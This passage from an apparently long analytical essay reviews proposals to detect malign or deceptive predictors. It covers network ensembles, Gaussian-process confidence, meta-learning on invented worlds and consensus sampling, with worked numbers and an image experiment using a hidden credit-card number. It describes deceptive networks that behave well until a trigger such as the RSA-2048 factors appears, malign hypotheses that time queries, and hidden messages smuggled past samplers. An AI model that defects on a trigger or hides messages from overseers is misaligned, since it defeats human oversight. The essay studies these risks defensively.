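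In the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Hubinger said that the implicit prior of neural networks might be malign even if the Solomonoff prior is not, and that he wasn't sure the two priors had much to do with each other. Demski replied that in that case he would argue strongly for replacing neural networks with more direct approximations of the Solomonoff prior, but conceded that this would mean giving up a lot. If Hubinger is right, we can learn little about how often training produces a malign network by counting the bits in programs.

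### Training several networks

The obvious substitute for a list of hypotheses is to train several networks from different random starting parameters and query whenever they disagree. Kosoy suggested this, along with adding noise during training. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls the general scheme the consensus algorithm.

One commenter on Cohen's post worried that such networks would have "correlated weirdnesses", since they share a prior and learn from the same data. Cohen agreed, and said he claimed to have solved the problem only for idealized Bayesian reasoning. Hubinger thought there was strong evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and that the differences shrink as networks grow.

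How much this matters depends on what varies between runs. Suppose each run has an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a safe network. Then 44 runs give a 99 per cent chance of at least one safe network. If each run's chance is one in 10,000, reaching 99 per cent takes about 46,000 runs. But suppose instead that the training method produces either only safe networks or only unsafe ones, with a 10 per cent chance that they are safe. Then even after a thousand runs, the chance that any of the networks is safe is still 10 per cent. Demski suspected that almost all of our uncertainty is of this second kind.

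SoerenMind, a commenter on Demski's post, proposed using a single training run instead of several. Approximate Bayesian methods can draw, say, 100 networks from the posterior after that run, and Bayesian active learning by disagreement can then be used to find the inputs on which the networks differ most. The draws are independent by design, but exact sampling takes too much computation for deep networks.

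Sampling draws hypotheses in proportion to their weight, so even perfect samples would almost always miss the true hypothesis in the earlier example. If the malign program leads by 2²⁰ to one, 100 draws include the true program about once in 10,500 attempts, and a 99 per cent chance of including it takes 4.8 million draws. The pessimistic imitator would do better because it ranks hypotheses by weight, and the true program ranks second.

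### When none of the networks is exactly right

The consensus algorithm also has to keep an honest network on the list. Demski imagines a system that learns to imitate a woman called Sally. After a while the leading hypotheses all model her well in ordinary situations, but each has, by luck, got different quirks right. A benign one is right about her opinions on flowers, and a malign one about her opinions on butter. If butter then unexpectedly becomes the focus of her life, the malign hypothesis will predict her better than the benign one.

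Suppose the malign hypothesis gives a 90 per cent probability to each of her next 20 remarks about butter, and the benign one gives 50 per cent. The benign hypothesis then falls behind by a factor of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. If the system keeps only hypotheses with at least one ten-thousandth of the total weight, it drops the benign one, and the malign ones that remain can agree on a false answer.

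Cohen replied that luck should favour malign and benign hypotheses equally. For every malign hypothesis that contains information about butter, there should be a benign one that does too, so the outcome still depends on the relative weight of the two kinds. He said this holds for a search through all reasonable hypotheses, but granted that a search using less compute might miss the benign version. That caveat applies to an ensemble of 100 networks, which is a search using very little compute.

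It is also unclear what to do with a network that makes a mistake. The threshold vote removes a hypothesis after one error. All real networks make errors, so this rule would soon empty an ensemble of 100, and each replacement would require another training run. If the developers keep networks that have erred, a malign one can lie or force a query repeatedly.

Demski thought malign hypotheses' control over the timing of queries was a decisive problem, more so than cost. Cohen answered that a malign hypothesis can signal "now" only once, because the false prediction that forces the query also eliminates the hypothesis. If it forces the query at step 469,712, the timing carries about 20 bits, which he didn't think could cause a catastrophe. This reply depends on eliminating hypotheses that make false predictions, so it doesn't apply to an ensemble that forgives mistakes.

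### Confidence without a second network

Kosoy also suggested measuring confidence with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which a function's values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Very wide networks with random parameters behave approximately like one, so developers can calculate a forecast and its standard deviation without training many networks. The system would query when the standard deviation is large. Hubinger's reply dealt with separately trained networks and did not address this idea.

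However, once the designers have fixed a Gaussian process, the standard deviation of a forecast depends on which inputs the data cover and how noisy the answers are, but not on the answers themselves. If the answers to two questions have a correlation of 0.9 before any data arrive, observing the first exactly reduces the standard deviation of the second to 44 per cent of its original value, whatever the first answer is. The method therefore detects unfamiliar questions, much like the distance check of Plaut and colleagues, but it could miss agents inside a malign hypothesis who lie in answer to familiar questions.

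Another of Kosoy's ideas is a more direct way to find a rival hypothesis. For each prediction, the developers would train a second network to give the opposite answer, then compare how long the two networks took to train or how large their parameters became. If the second network was about as easy to train, the question is open and the system should query. This requires a training run per question, and Kosoy offered it only as speculation. It may also find too many rivals, because a large network can often memorize a single exception with little extra training or parameter growth.

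### Practice on invented worlds

Kosoy's most detailed proposal is to train a single predictor to abstain. Its training data would come from artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior, such as short programs with limited computing resources, or networks with random parameters. Because every world is new, the predictor has to learn how to learn, which researchers call meta-learning. For each forecast it earns

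1 − (1 − d) × (the largest value of (p + a)/(q + a) over all outcomes).

Here p is the probability the predictor gave an outcome, q is the outcome's true probability in that world, and a and d are small positive numbers (ε and δ in Kosoy's notation). A query gets a reward of 0, a perfect forecast gets d, and a forecast that greatly overstates some outcome gets a large negative reward. With d = 0.1 and a = 0.01, giving 50 per cent to an outcome whose true probability is 1 per cent gets about −22. Kosoy said the formula was probably not quite right but that something in this direction might work.

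Hubinger objected that a high score wouldn't show that the network was trying to earn it, since a deceptive network could do well throughout training in order to serve another goal. Kosoy answered that developers could compare the network's score with the theoretical best, and that malign agents would have no way to attack during training because they could learn so little about the real universe.

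Hubinger then raised what he called the RSA-2048 problem. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody knew at the time. A network could behave well until it saw the two primes, and developers couldn't test that case without factoring the number. Kosoy replied that developers don't have to find failures that rare. If they run the predictor in n artificial worlds, each for as long as they intend to use it, they can reduce the probability of failure to the order of 1/n. Hubinger accepted this for failures that occur at random, but not for failures triggered by a condition that holds only in real use.

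Hubinger's comparison of honest and deceptive goals, described earlier, also assumes that training differs from use. Kosoy expected her artificial worlds to remove that difference. Hubinger thought any competitive system would need text from the internet, which would reveal the year and much else. He argued that training on artificial worlds alone could not produce a system that accomplishes things in the real world, and that later training on real data would swamp what the system had learned from the artificial worlds. He also noted that successful network designs suit patterns common in our world. Kosoy thought these designs were only weakly specific, and that random networks of the same design could serve as the prior. She also argued that deep learning does well with plentiful data, and since artificial data are unlimited, deep learning might use them to find a learner that needs less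 real data.

Hubinger's doubt about competitiveness is serious, but the proposal has a problem even if all of Kosoy's assumptions hold. The 1/n failure rate is an average over all the worlds in the prior. If our world has prior weight w, its failure rate could be as high as 1/(n × w). For a world of 1,000 bits, n would have to exceed 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for the guarantee to limit the failure rate at all. Kosoy acknowledged that her bounds scale with the prior weight of the true world.

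The artificial worlds would also include malign ones. In the 980-bit example, for every training world that runs the honest program, about a million run the malign program. In those worlds the false bit at step T is the correct answer, so the predictor learns to predict it. With d = 0.1 and a = 0.01, answering earns more on average than querying once the malign program's lead exceeds about 900 to one. To make querying the better choice at a lead of 2²⁰, the designers have to set a below about nine in a million. Answering then earns less than querying whenever the predictor gives an impossible outcome a probability of more than one in a million, so it will query very often. To choose a suitable value of a, the designers need an upper limit on the lead of malign hypotheses over the true one, which is the same unknown ratio that Kosoy's threshold vote depends on.

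### What each answer costs

Christiano pointed out that the ratio also affects running costs. He expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, as a trained network does. A predictor that has to consult every plausible hypothesis before answering could cost ε/δ times as much per prediction. If one network's answer costs a tenth of a cent and malign hypotheses outweigh the true one by 20 bits, the predictor's answer would cost about $1,000. At 30 bits it would cost more than a million dollars. Human answers are a one-off expense, since each query eliminates a hypothesis, but the computing cost recurs with every prediction until the list of hypotheses has shrunk.

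Kosoy hoped to avoid this with an algorithm that, like a malign hypothesis, considers the few plausible alternatives without running them all. She accepted that safety would trade off against capability, and thought developers would have to balance the two according to outside dangers, such as competing unaligned AI systems. The system she had in mind would help design its successor, so it wouldn't have to be efficient enough to drive cars.

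Demski estimated that a consensus among 100 networks would take 100 times as much computation as ordinary deep learning. Cohen replied that the increase would be small, because a learner already has to consider many hypotheses to find the best one and only needs to keep the runners-up, and because training takes most of the computation. Demski agreed that this was true of an ideal search for the MAP hypothesis, but said that gradient descent takes less computation because it never compares hypotheses in this way. Its only runners-up are earlier versions of the same network, which are mostly worse and too similar to the final one. He added that some research traces a trained network's abilities to small parts of the network that were there from the start. If so, the early versions may already contain the beginnings of whatever is malign in the final one. He therefore expected a consensus of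 N networks to require N separate training runs and N networks running for every answer.

It is unclear how large N must be. To illustrate what an exact copy of a person would require, Demski supposed a brain with only 100 neurons, each with ten meaningfully different possible configurations. That already gives 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses. Cohen said he didn't advocate training 10¹⁰⁰ networks and didn't think it would help much. He expected a good search procedure to propose a much shorter list that still included an accurate model. The two couldn't settle whether the list would also include an honest one.

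### Consensus among existing models

Consensus sampling, described earlier, avoids the search by combining k finished models, of which the user assumes that s are safe. It draws candidate outputs from them and abstains after R rejections. The exact rule of Kalai and colleagues is to accept a candidate with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the output) / (average of all k probabilities).

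The probability of abstaining is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average in the numerator. Kalai and colleagues prove that any method that abstains less has a higher worst-case risk relative to the s safest models. They also show that an unsafe model can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information through an answer. For R = 4 the limit is about 2.3 bits per answer, but the total can grow over repeated answers.

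They tested the sampler on images from three sources. Two were ordinary samples from Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images. The third source's images looked just as ordinary but hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number, which a decoder recovered from all 150 of them. The table below shows how often the sampler abstained with s = 2 and 30 prompts. The last column is calculated from the formula with Z = 1/2.

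| Rounds R | Share of prompts on which the sampler abstained | Share expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% |

The algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number, whereas choosing a source at random would do so a third of the time. With only 30 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 12 per cent. Z is 1/2 because the two safe sources were the same model and so agreed perfectly. The abstention rates are about the best one can expect with one hostile source in three. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check.

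Separately trained models agree much less. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which language models shared very little probability on long outputs, even when trained in the same way. Suppose two safe models give the same probabilities for each word, except that each reserves 1 per cent for words the other never uses. Over 1,000 words, the probability they share falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the third model contributes nothing, the sampler needs about 32,000 rounds to have an even chance of answering, and the limit on risk is then 32,000 times the average risk of the safe models. That may be acceptable if a safe model would hide a message once in 10²⁰ answers, but not if it would err once in a million. Short answers are easier, because two models that give similar probabilities for a yes-or-no question overlap almost completely.

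*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less. When it has rejected every candidate, it returns one of them half the time instead of abstaining. In the image experiment with R = 1, this would return a hidden credit card number one time in six, because a third of the candidates come from the hostile source and half of those would be returned.

The low overlap doesn't contradict Hubinger's claim that networks from the same training process behave alike. Two networks can word their answers differently and still share a goal that leads both to give the same false "yes" at the same moment. The sampler would then abstain on long answers because of harmless differences in wording, but let the shared false "yes" through. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about deliberate attacks. Someone who plants a hidden trigger has to plant the same one in more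 than k − s models, which is hard if different groups built them, but some prompts that bypass safety training work on many models regardless of who trained them.

They suggest training or combining models so that they overlap more while still failing independently. For example, several large models could each write a short hint for one small model that developers trust not to hide messages, and the small model would write the answer. Every answer would then come from the same small model, so overlap should be high. But a hint can be a lie, and a small model that can't check it may repeat it.
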